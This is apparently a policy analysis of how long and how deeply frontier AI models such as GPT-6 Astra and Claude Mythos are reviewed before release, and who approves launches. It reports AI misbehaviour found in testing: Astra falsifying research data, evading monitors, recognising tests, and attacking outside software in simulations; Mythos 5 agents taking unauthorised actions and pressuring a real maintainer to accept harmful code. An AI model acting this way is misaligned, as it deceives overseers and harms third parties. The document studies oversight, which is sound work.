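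| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra | Neither, for the released model |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating | Result of review |
| 3 September | Released Astra | End of the pre-release period |

The two-week pause is the easiest interval to miscount. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it used the time to harden its research systems, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Some of that work was examination, but of the systems around the model. Adding those 14 days to the 27 between the warning and the release would overstate the period by half. It could also count some days twice, because OpenAI has not said when the pause began or ended. The pause's length is also uncertain, since 杨 reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, written for a Chinese financial news site, that OpenAI's chief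 executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused Astra's training for more than two weeks.

The period from 7 August to 1 September is harder to divide into review and repair because staff were doing both. They were reviewing Astra by gathering evidence on what it could do and testing its safeguards more heavily, while also making repairs by encrypting checkpoints, isolating test environments and restricting network access.

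The repairs probably slowed the review. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met the new security rules, though OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work across first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference in early August that the company was slowing its testing while it upgraded security. For part of this period, then, the review took more days but OpenAI did less testing per day.

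The restart on 28 August is also misleading because OpenAI was referring to a training run for later versions, not the released model. It had held that run back until the training environment met higher standards. Anyone who took the restart as the end of a hold on the released model would conclude that OpenAI finished training Astra, reviewed it and launched it in six days. The run is some evidence of how OpenAI manages risk during development, but it should count towards the review of whichever model comes out of it.

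OpenAI's review of Astra took longer than the two days between its Critical rating and its launch, because the rating was a result of the review. But on 1 September the company was still running a new round of attacks on Astra's safeguards, so either staff finished and assessed that work within two days or some of it continued after launch. Knowing the date of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation would help to settle this, because it would show when the evidence was ready for a decision.

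Small dating errors matter for intervals this short. OpenAI dated the conclusion about Astra to 6 August in its warning, but to 7 August in its post of 18 August. A one-day difference would change a two-day interval by half, though it hardly affects one of four weeks.

At most, these dates show that Astra's review lasted at least about a month, with an unknown share of that time spent on repair. They do not show that it was shorter than GPT-5.6's. The 36 days for GPT-5.6 are counted from the day outsiders got access, while the 27 days for Astra are counted from a warning that followed several days of internal tests. Comparing the two figures directly would make review time appear 25% shorter for the riskier model only because the counts start at different points.

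### Comparing GPU-hours

Computing power looks like a better measure of automated testing because it doesn't depend on when the review started. OpenAI has published a figure for both models in A100-equivalent GPU-hours. One unit is the work that an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, does in an hour.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. For Astra, which has a higher risk rating, it reports an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for "one measured portion" of its automated attack testing. The Astra figure is 71% lower, but it covers only part of that testing, so the difference doesn't show that testing fell as risk rose.

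That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two figures cover different things. The GPT-5.6 figure is a total across several search methods. The Astra figure covers one part of the work, and within that part it counts only the computing used to run Astra itself, leaving out the models that attacked it and the models that helped them. Astra's total was therefore:

total = 200,000 / (p × s)

Here *p* is the share of all computing in Astra's automated attack testing that was measured, and *s* is the share of that measured computing that went to running Astra. The total matches GPT-5.6's 700,000 GPU-hours when p × s is 2/7, or about 0.29. If both shares were 80%, the total would be 312,500 GPU-hours, 55% less than for GPT-5.6. If both were 50%, it would be 800,000, or 14% more. OpenAI has not published either share, so the figures don't show whether the total rose or fell.

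OpenAI also does not say whether its 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6 include the attacking models. If they don't, the figure should be compared with 200,000 / p, and Astra's testing was larger only if the measured portion made up less than 29% of the work.

Even two complete totals would not show how thorough the testing was. OpenAI argues that its newer attackers, such as GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models, get more out of each GPU-hour. Astra also uses far fewer tokens (the units of text a model produces) than GPT-5.6 Sol on some hacking tasks, so an hour of computing may cover more attacks on Astra, unless each token takes much more computing to produce. Staff also already had a collection of known jailbreaks from earlier models to retry.

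The results of the searches are more informative. With the best universal jailbreak OpenAI found, GPT-5.6 could solve 83% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark when nothing blocked it. With the safeguards on, it first solved 10%, then none after staff strengthened them. For Astra, the old jailbreaks and variations on them produced no working attacks on the benchmark OpenAI used, but new searches did find ways to get help with writing attacks, which staff then countered. Both efforts found real weaknesses before launch. However, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI's searches had evidently missed some, despite using several hundred thousand GPU-hours.

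Counting tests has similar problems. For Astra, OpenAI dropped three older hacking evaluations, two of them because models had become too good for the scores to be useful, and added harder ones. In a simple tally, an old test that every new model passes would count as much as one that experts spend days supervising.

Models that a company releases together allow a cleaner comparison, since the date and the developer are the same. On 22 September OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card. It treated both as High in biology but ran its tests for Critical biological capability only on GPT-6 Sol, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High capability. A comparison of tiers would have missed this difference in testing, since both models were in the same tier. The example shows that OpenAI adjusts its testing to measured capability, but not by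 how much, since the skipped tests were automated and might have taken little effort to run.

### Delays and fixed waits

An announced delay shows more commitment than a promise to be careful because delays are expensive, but a developer's spending doesn't measure how intensively it reviews a model. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. This added cost grows with use, even if staff learn nothing new about a model. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Astra played no part in that incident, so none of this money should be counted as spending on Astra's review.

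The length of a delay is the difference between the actual and planned release dates, and companies seldom publish the planned date. Outsiders know that OpenAI's Astra was late, for example, but not by how much. When OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra down, a White House official confirmed to Axios that the company planned to delay the release, but the timing remained unclear. Eleven days later, 杨 reported, executives still had no estimate of how long a delay the new security process would cause.

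Delays can also make it look as though companies review riskier models more intensively when they don't. If a company builds the stronger safeguards a riskier model needs only after a warning about the model, its riskier releases will have longer gaps between the warning and launch, even if staff test every model for the same number of hours. A company that prepares its safeguards a year ahead will have a short gap and look careless. An outsider should therefore record delays separately from testing time.

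Anthropic's recent decisions raise the same problem at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the company said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

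The six-week delay is evidence that competition does not always override other concerns. But it comes before pretraining, the first main stage of training, when there is no checkpoint to examine. It adds review time to the next model only if staff use the six weeks to prepare better tests, or if the company does not shorten the later review to catch up. An outsider could check the second possibility by comparing the time from the end of training to release with that of earlier models, if Anthropic publishes both dates.

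In the same announcement, Amodei introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more powerful. The company calls this an experiment. Unlike the safety frameworks, it sets a minimum number of days, but it applies only to this internal use, not to public release.

A fixed minimum also hides differences below it. Outsiders will see a 14-day interval whether a model needs four days of checks or twelve, and will see the actual review time only if it exceeds 14 days. Among models with short reviews, the scaling slope will look like zero even if staff work three times as long on the riskier ones. What staff do during the wait also matters, because leaving a model alone for two weeks would satisfy the rule as well as testing it would. The most useful thing Anthropic could publish about the wait is how often it lasts longer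 than 14 days, and whether those extensions follow worrying test results.

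## Time given to outside testers

Outsiders can find out how long external testing took more easily than how long internal review took, because the developer and the tester both know the figure and either can publish it. Their figures do not always match. OpenAI's system card for o3, released in April 2025, said METR's pre-release testing took 15 days, while METR's own report said three weeks, according to miclchen's index of published testing times, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

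OpenAI and METR may have counted the same period differently, since fifteen working days fill three calendar weeks. In that case both figures are right. If OpenAI meant calendar days, its figure covers only 10 or 11 working days, four or five fewer than METR's. They may also have stopped counting at different points, such as the last test run and the last draft of the report. A comparison between o3 and another model could therefore use a testing time for o3 that is wrong by as much as a third.

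### Access window, working time and depth

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR therefore had up to four weeks of access before release, though it describes three weeks of evaluation. For Claude Opus 4.5, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of attacks on the model.

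Some outside testing continues after launch. Outside testers tested GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI launched it on 13 May. Only the first two and a half months or so of testing could have influenced the launch, so counting the whole period would overstate the pre-release time by about half.

Depth of access is what testers can see and switch off while they work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into three levels. With black-box access, testers send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or lets testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives testers access to all of the model's internal activity. The paper treats time and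 the information testers receive about the model separately.

Even black-box access can vary, for example in whether the safeguards are on. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters off, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The model itself still refused many requests, which limited what SecureBio could conclude from one set of practical tasks. For GPT-5.6 and Astra, SecureBio also had a version trained to refuse very little. OpenAI rated all three models High in biology, so SecureBio's access deepened without a change of tier.

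Testers also learn more if they can read a model's written reasoning, which helps them tell whether a failure was deliberate. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo was never able to read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's with that of the older GPT-5.5.

With internal documents, testers can check a company's claims as well as its model. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI told METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. Charnock and colleagues rank such yes-or-no statements lowest on their scale for information about internal tests, and full reports and transcripts highest. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it relied on a detailed internal document and did not test the model.

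The computing capacity available to testers also matters. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra worked as a researcher on a simulated study of AI welfare and falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). If Apollo had run the test only 100 times, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Testers with three days of high-speed access can therefore find rare behaviour that they would miss in a longer period with tight usage limits.

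### The published figures

miclchen used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to research the index, then spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to consult the originals. The entry for GPT-5.5 agrees with OpenAI's card. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the index credits "Stein et al." with a sentence that also appears word for word in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues, so the credit may be wrong even if the fact is right. Most of the other entries rest on sentences that miclchen quotes from system cards and METR's reports.

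The table adds three releases that came after the index's last entry. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test one of them, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release.

Business days here are Mondays to Fridays, including public holidays, and a stated week counts as five business days. The tiers are the developers' own. GPT-4.5's "Medium" comes from an older version of OpenAI's framework, and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) refer to the protections it applied to a model.

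| Release | Tier | Outside tester | Published time | Business days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | ASL-2 | METR | Most work done in one week | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Medium | METR | 7 days of access | 5 | miclchen |
| o3, April 2025 | Below High | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 10–15 | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | High in biology | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks of work | 20 (window), 15 (work) | miclchen |
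| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | ASL-3 | AISI | Under a week | At most 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | High in biology | METR | Two weeks | 10 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | ASL-3 | AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | ASL-3 | CAISI | One-week window | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | ASL-3 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
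| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | ASL-3 | CAISI | One-week window | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | High in biology and cybersecurity | SecureBio | 2–9 April | 6 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | High in biology and cybersecurity | Private attack testers | Began 36 days before release | Up to 26 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Same biological safeguards as Mythos 5 | AISI | None before release | 0 | Ticong |
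| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology | Apollo | 3 days | Up to 3 | OpenAI |

The index covers only models with a stated or approximate testing duration, so the figures may not represent normal practice, as miclchen warns. Google's only entry is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, which outside testers had for "a number of weeks".

Comparisons are fairest when the developer and tester stay the same. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week for GPT-4.5 to two or three weeks for o3 and three for GPT-5, which OpenAI rated High in biology. It then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an update within the same tier. Review proportional to risk would look roughly like this, with more time for a model that enters a higher tier and less for one that stays in it. But this series covers only four models and ends in November 2025.

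The time AISI had to test Anthropic's models did not consistently rise with their capability. AISI had at most five business days for Sonnet 4.5, six for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three. All three models had the same AI Safety Level, so these figures can't show how testing time changes when the level does.

The table doesn't give figures for any one tester on both a High and a Critical OpenAI model. METR had 15 business days on GPT-5 and Apollo had three on Astra, but this doesn't establish that testing time was cut by 80%. METR was testing how well a model can carry out long tasks on its own, while Apollo was looking for deception, and the two might have needed different amounts of time even for the same model.

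The 36 days for GPT-5.6 are hard to compare for a similar reason. They are counted from when private firms started attacking the safeguards, and don't measure how many days each firm worked. Four private firms did similar work on Astra, but OpenAI's description of it doesn't give a start date. If those firms also began weeks before the launch, outside testing of Astra lasted much longer than Apollo's three days.

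### The standard of 20 business days

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides a benchmark for these figures. Developers can sign the voluntary code to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, states that 20 business days are often necessary for substantially novel systems.

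Only two access windows in the table reach the standard of 20 business days. METR's window for GPT-5 was exactly 20 if access lasted until release. The window for GPT-5.6 was up to 26, or 24 excluding two US public holidays. No published working time reaches the standard. AISI spent three days on Opus 4.6 and Apollo spent three on Astra, which is 15% of the standard in each case.

These shortfalls do not show that anyone broke the Code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and o3 came out before it existed. The word "most" also allows for some quicker evaluations, and one organisation's testing is only part of how a developer evaluates a model. At one point Charnock and colleagues say the Code requires the 20 days, but the wording miclchen quotes is weaker.

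The case for 20 days is that testers need time to build new tests. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, testers mostly use public benchmarks and tools they already have, and usually cannot design a new method, adapt an old one or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. Longer access also lets testers run each test more times, which makes the results more reliable. Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of testers stays the same, so more days always mean more expert hours. In practice, an organisation might assign two people to a model for five weeks or ten people for one week, for the same number of expert hours.

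Outside testers can find some weaknesses quickly, but they also need time after the first serious finding to check the developer's fixes. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work, and it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final version worked because the copy OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. Confirming the repair would have taken another round of testing.

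Computing budgets can also limit what outside testers find. AISI capped GPT-5.5 at 50 million tokens of text per attempt on narrow hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. Performance was still improving at those caps, so a larger budget could have revealed more capability even without more days of testing.

A developer could meet a uniform 20-day minimum with the same window for every release, so the minimum would not by itself make review proportional to risk. The same is true of Anthropic's 14-day wait. Charnock and colleagues come closer to a proportional rule, but for the depth of access rather than its length. They suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, that grey-box access might suit a significant jump in capability, and that white-box access might suit a step change or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

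Astra was a candidate for the deepest access under that scheme because it was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, but the access OpenAI describes was shallower. The four private firms could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack, which counts as grey-box access. Apollo could read the model's reasoning, which counts as black-box access. Both are more than an ordinary user gets, and OpenAI argues that the extra visibility let the firms search for weak points far more systematically. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

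### When testers ran out of time

Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. That left Apollo at most eight business days, and Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

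Testers can shorten reviews by reusing what they built for earlier models only if those tests work on the new model. Apollo judged that it would need new experiments for Opus 4.6, so automating the old ones would not have helped. Anthropic could have given Apollo more time only by starting earlier or launching later. A record that showed only whether Apollo had access would still list Opus 4.6 as tested, so records would be more useful if they also showed whether the tester reached a conclusion.

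Apollo reported results for Astra, but concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. The testing window was limited, and Astra often showed awareness that it was being tested, which may lead a model to behave better than it would elsewhere. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of testing in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%.

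Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. It reached a weaker conclusion about Astra, even though OpenAI's cyber rating was Critical for Astra and only High for GPT-5.5. Lack of time may explain only part of the difference. Repeating the same tests for another month would have produced more samples, but Astra would still often have suspected a test. Extra time would have helped mainly if Apollo had used it to design tests that Astra was less likely to recognise.

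AISI said more directly that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It examined whether Astra had abilities that could help it escape monitoring, such as solving mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. It estimated that Astra could do this with 50% reliability for problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent acting over many steps, so it was less clear how the model might get around monitors in practice.

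The missing tests concerned a risk that OpenAI said had grown. Its own evaluations found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade monitors when told to. AISI's testing therefore had a gap where a riskier model most needed an outside check, though OpenAI had tested some of this internally, including whether Astra could hide acts of sabotage.

AISI was also using simulated hacking exercises at the time to test whether Astra would attack outside software projects to reach its goal. It ran these tests before release, with Astra's cyber filters off. Astra attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published 25 days after the launch, reports that Astra did this more often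 than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

A count of pre-release testing time should exclude work done after launch, which can lead to better safeguards but cannot inform the decision to release. For example, AISI was still investigating whether Astra misbehaved only when it realised that the exercise was simulated, which affects how worrying the result is. SecureBio planned to rerun its GPT-5.5 tests on the released model, which differed slightly from the checkpoints it had tested.

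AISI has kept its access to versions with fewer safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) covers tests of both models on a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled. The abstract does not give the number of days the work took, so it is evidence about the depth of the testing but not the time given to it.

### Why developers keep windows short

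Launch dates are the simplest explanation for how much time outside testers get. According to miclchen, Anthropic said the testing of Sonnet 4.5 was arranged on "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". AISI received an early version on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model a week later.

A fixed deadline can unintentionally leave outside testers less time with the stronger model. OpenAI gave METR access to o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and to the larger o1-preview on 3 September. METR ended its work on both on 9 September, three days before OpenAI launched them together, so it had 12 days with the smaller model and six with the larger one. If a company's most capable model is usually the last to be ready, a shared deadline will tend to produce a negative scaling slope.

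Developers also have a technical reason to start outside testing late. They keep changing a model until shortly before release, so a version that testers receive four weeks early may differ too much from the final one. Charnock and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of the 20-day standard. But testers could use an early checkpoint to design and debug their tests, then repeat the most important ones on a near-final version. SecureBio's work on two successive checkpoints of GPT-5.5 shows that a developer can provide more than one, although eight days left little time to build anything new between them.

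Security is a more serious objection. Testers with deep access could leak trade secrets, learn how to defeat the safeguards or, in an extreme case, misuse a version that refuses nothing. Each of these is more dangerous with a more capable model, so a careful developer might give a Critical model to fewer people, for less time, than a High one. Outside access would then fall as risk rose, because of caution rather than haste.

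Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce this danger with methods that other industries already use. Testers can work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers, or come to the developer's offices. Their accounts can expire automatically, and the developer can log what each tester does. These measures take staff time to set up. Staff shortages are another reason for short testing windows, because employees have to supervise outside testing throughout. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the testing and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

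OpenAI also says that working with the same private firms across several launches has let them learn its policies and refine their attacks. A firm that already knows the system can start useful work on its first day, so it may accomplish more in a week than it did two years ago. This argument is convincing for repeated attacks on similar safeguards, but familiarity with the system would not have helped Apollo with Opus 4.6, because the necessary experiments did not yet exist.

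### The US review window

Governments now influence who tests a model first. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking federal agencies to create a voluntary testing framework within 60 days. Under this framework, a developer could ask the government to assess a model's hacking ability on a classified benchmark. If the director of the National Security Agency decided that the ability was advanced enough, the developer could give federal testers access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners" (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

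Under the order, developers choose whether to take part and when to release, and the government gets no power to block a launch. Thirty days is the maximum testing window, so a company that gave federal testers two days would still comply. A full 30-day window would contain 20 to 22 business days, enough to meet the EU benchmark.

The framework could tie outside testing to risk more closely than company practice has, because only models above a capability threshold qualify. But the threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The benchmark is also classified, so outsiders may not know which models crossed the threshold and could struggle to tell a developer that skipped the review from one whose model did not need it.

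Giving the US government access first could also leave other outside testers with less time. If a company has a testable model 36 days before launch and gives the government exclusive access for the first 30, its other outside testers would have six days. Total outside testing time might increase even though AISI, Apollo and SecureBio each got less. The developer could avoid this by delaying the launch or, depending on how the framework defines "trusted partners", by letting organisations outside that group start earlier.

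The definition was not public in the months after the order. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete but gave no details. The administration planned to discuss it with companies the next day. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, a week after OpenAI released Astra.

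### Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

Around the same time, on 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, one of the most capable models, without letting AISI test it first. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, writes that the decision caused concern inside the British government and at AISI. The Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies. As of 10 September, neither side had said that the relationship had ended or made clear whether AISI would receive the model later.

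Earlier, AISI had unusually deep access at Anthropic. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, along with configurations and security information that the public did not have. Their findings had led Anthropic to change its defences. If AISI tested Mythos 5.1 only after its release, it could not influence the safeguards in place at launch.

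Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch, so nationality could partly explain the change. But the restriction alone does not explain it, because AISI tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected US organisations after a US government review.

An incident during AISI's own tests may also explain why it missed Mythos 5.1. A few weeks before the launch, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent used invented identities to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic afterwards paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment,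 but Ticong does not report that this was why AISI missed the model.

If the incident was the reason, AISI lost access partly because its testing had exposed dangerous behaviour. Anthropic could defend a pause as preventing another escape, especially with a model at least as capable. It could also have offered a fully simulated test, like the one AISI ran on Astra, in which the model could not reach any real system.

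A missed test is also different from a short one. A lighter outside review of Mythos 5.1 could have been reasonable in biology, where little had changed, but it was harder to justify in cybersecurity, because AISI had just seen the previous version attack a real project. In Anthropic's own simulations, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Mythos 5.1, but AISI had no opportunity to check that result before launch. Afterwards, it could test the public version, Fable 5.1, but only with the filters on.

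## Who must approve a release

AISI could not have stopped the release of Mythos 5.1, even if it had tested the model before launch. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people inside the company decide whether to release a model. Outsiders can ask who those people are, what they must read before deciding, and whether a more dangerous model needs a higher level of approval.

### Who decides at each company

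OpenAI publishes the most detailed rules of the three. The chief executive or a delegate decides on each release after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's framework, the leadership that the group advises also appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without its participation. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster" and should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

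OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) says that the board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, oversees major model releases. The committee can require reports, but the framework does not make leadership wait for it before a launch. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate structure, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. The campaign welcomes a rule that directors deciding on safety and security must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. It matters whether the committee must in practice approve each release or may only intervene, because without required approval it can let every release through without reviewing it.

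OpenAI uses the same approver at every risk tier, but the evidence required for approval changes. For a model below High, the advisory group can work from the Capabilities Report, and it may recommend no further action if the automated tests stay under their preset scores. For a High model, the group also has to assess the Safeguards Report and consider how much danger other companies' models already pose. For a Critical model, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, so someone has to judge them well before launch. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adds a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the conditions that might invalidate it. The framework doesn't add an approver, and it refers to the Preparedness Framework for how the company decides on releases.

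At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings on a new model, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination of how the model changes the company's latest Risk Report. This is a separate question from whether to release the model. The evidence includes automated tests, uplift trials, attacks by outside experts and outside assessments, usually on several checkpoints. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first under the rewritten policy, Anthropic renamed the "Release decision process" section, partly because the assessment it describes also informs other decisions, such as whether to continue training.

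Anthropic requires higher approval in one case, which depends on the company's reasoning rather than the model's tier. According to GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if Anthropic goes ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. A very dangerous model with strong safeguards could therefore need fewer approvals than a less dangerous one that Anthropic justified by its marginal risk.

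Google DeepMind ties approval to the tier most directly. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, "an appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case for a model at the Critical level before general availability. Outsiders can't tell whether executives, engineers or lawyers sit on this body, or who approves a release to a few selected customers. frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section "thin" and criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page promises outside involvement "where required or appropriate", so it is optional in most cases.

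### A scale for sign-off

An outsider can rank these arrangements on a five-level scale, using only what a company has published about a specific decision:

- Level 0: the company doesn't state who approved the decision.
- Level 1: the model had to pass a check, but the company names nobody who decided.
- Level 2: a named body made a recommendation.
- Level 3: an executive, a designated officer or the board had to approve.
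- Level 4: reviewers outside the company could delay the release.

Each decision gets the highest level that the record supports. The numbers only show the order of the levels, so averaging them would be meaningless. A release can involve several decisions, each of which needs its own row.

| Decision | Developer's risk rating | Published approval | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, wide internal use, February 2026 | Risk assessment not yet complete | 24-hour alignment review | 1 |
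| Claude Mythos Preview, risk assessment, April 2026 | Catastrophic risk low | Responsible Scaling Officer | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, limited release, April 2026 | Catastrophic risk low | Nobody named | 0 |
| GPT-5.6, public release, July 2026 | High | Advisory group, then leadership (by rule) | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, wider internal use, 2026 | Possibly Critical, later Critical | Blocking alignment tests and a restricted period | 1 |
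| GPT-6 Astra, public release, September 2026 | Critical | Advisory group, then leadership | 3 |
| Any Google model at a Critical level | Critical | Unnamed governance body (by rule) | 3, if executives sit on it |

OpenAI's approval requirement for public releases is level 3 on this scale for both High and Critical models. This doesn't show that OpenAI is indifferent to risk. It already sends every covered release to its chief executive or a delegate for approval, even when the model is not especially dangerous, so it could move up the scale only by giving outsiders the power to delay a launch.

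None of these decisions reaches level 4, and the voluntary US testing framework would not have changed this.

The most restrictive decision in the table also has the lowest score on the scale. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public without publishing who made that decision, while the level 3 decisions include ordinary launches. The scale measures whose approval was required and does not measure how thoroughly the approvers reviewed the release.

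### What changed inside OpenAI for Astra

OpenAI describes the approval of Astra's public release in the same words it used for two models it rated High later that month. The internal Safeguards Report informed the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. Astra's Critical rating made more difference before the launch, when only OpenAI's staff could use the model.

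OpenAI's rules for High models already cover some internal use. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment. A model rated High only in biology needs tight security during development, but its misuse safeguards need to be ready only before external release.

OpenAI went further with Astra. It required safeguards for all internal use of the model with tools, whatever the scale, and work that did not comply had to stop until it did. It also introduced alignment tests that could block internal deployment, and it restricted internal use for an initial period before making Astra more widely available to employees as a coding agent.

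OpenAI's internal monitoring also reverses the usual burden of approval, so a worried employee doesn't first have to persuade an executive to stop an activity. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High rather than Critical. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all other use of the model with tools.

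OpenAI describes these gates only briefly in the card's account of internal deployment, without saying what score Astra needed to pass, how long the restricted period lasted or who could end it. The strength of a blocking test as a safeguard depends on whether anyone, such as a manager under deadline pressure, can waive it.

An outsider also cannot attribute all of this to the Critical rating. OpenAI introduced some controls after the Hugging Face break-in and others after its warning about Astra, all within a few weeks. Fortune reports that the company told journalists that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made the work more urgent. Later models could help to separate the two causes. The requirement depends on the tier if OpenAI holds back only Critical models for blocking tests and a restricted period, but OpenAI has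 raised the standard for both tiers if it holds back High models too.

OpenAI's written rule for a Critical model was to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. With Astra, it acted less strictly than the rule required, pausing some work and continuing smaller-scale training under tighter controls. It then confirmed the Critical rating in the same post that declared the safeguards sufficient for release, so on paper it never had a confirmed Critical model without adequate safeguards.

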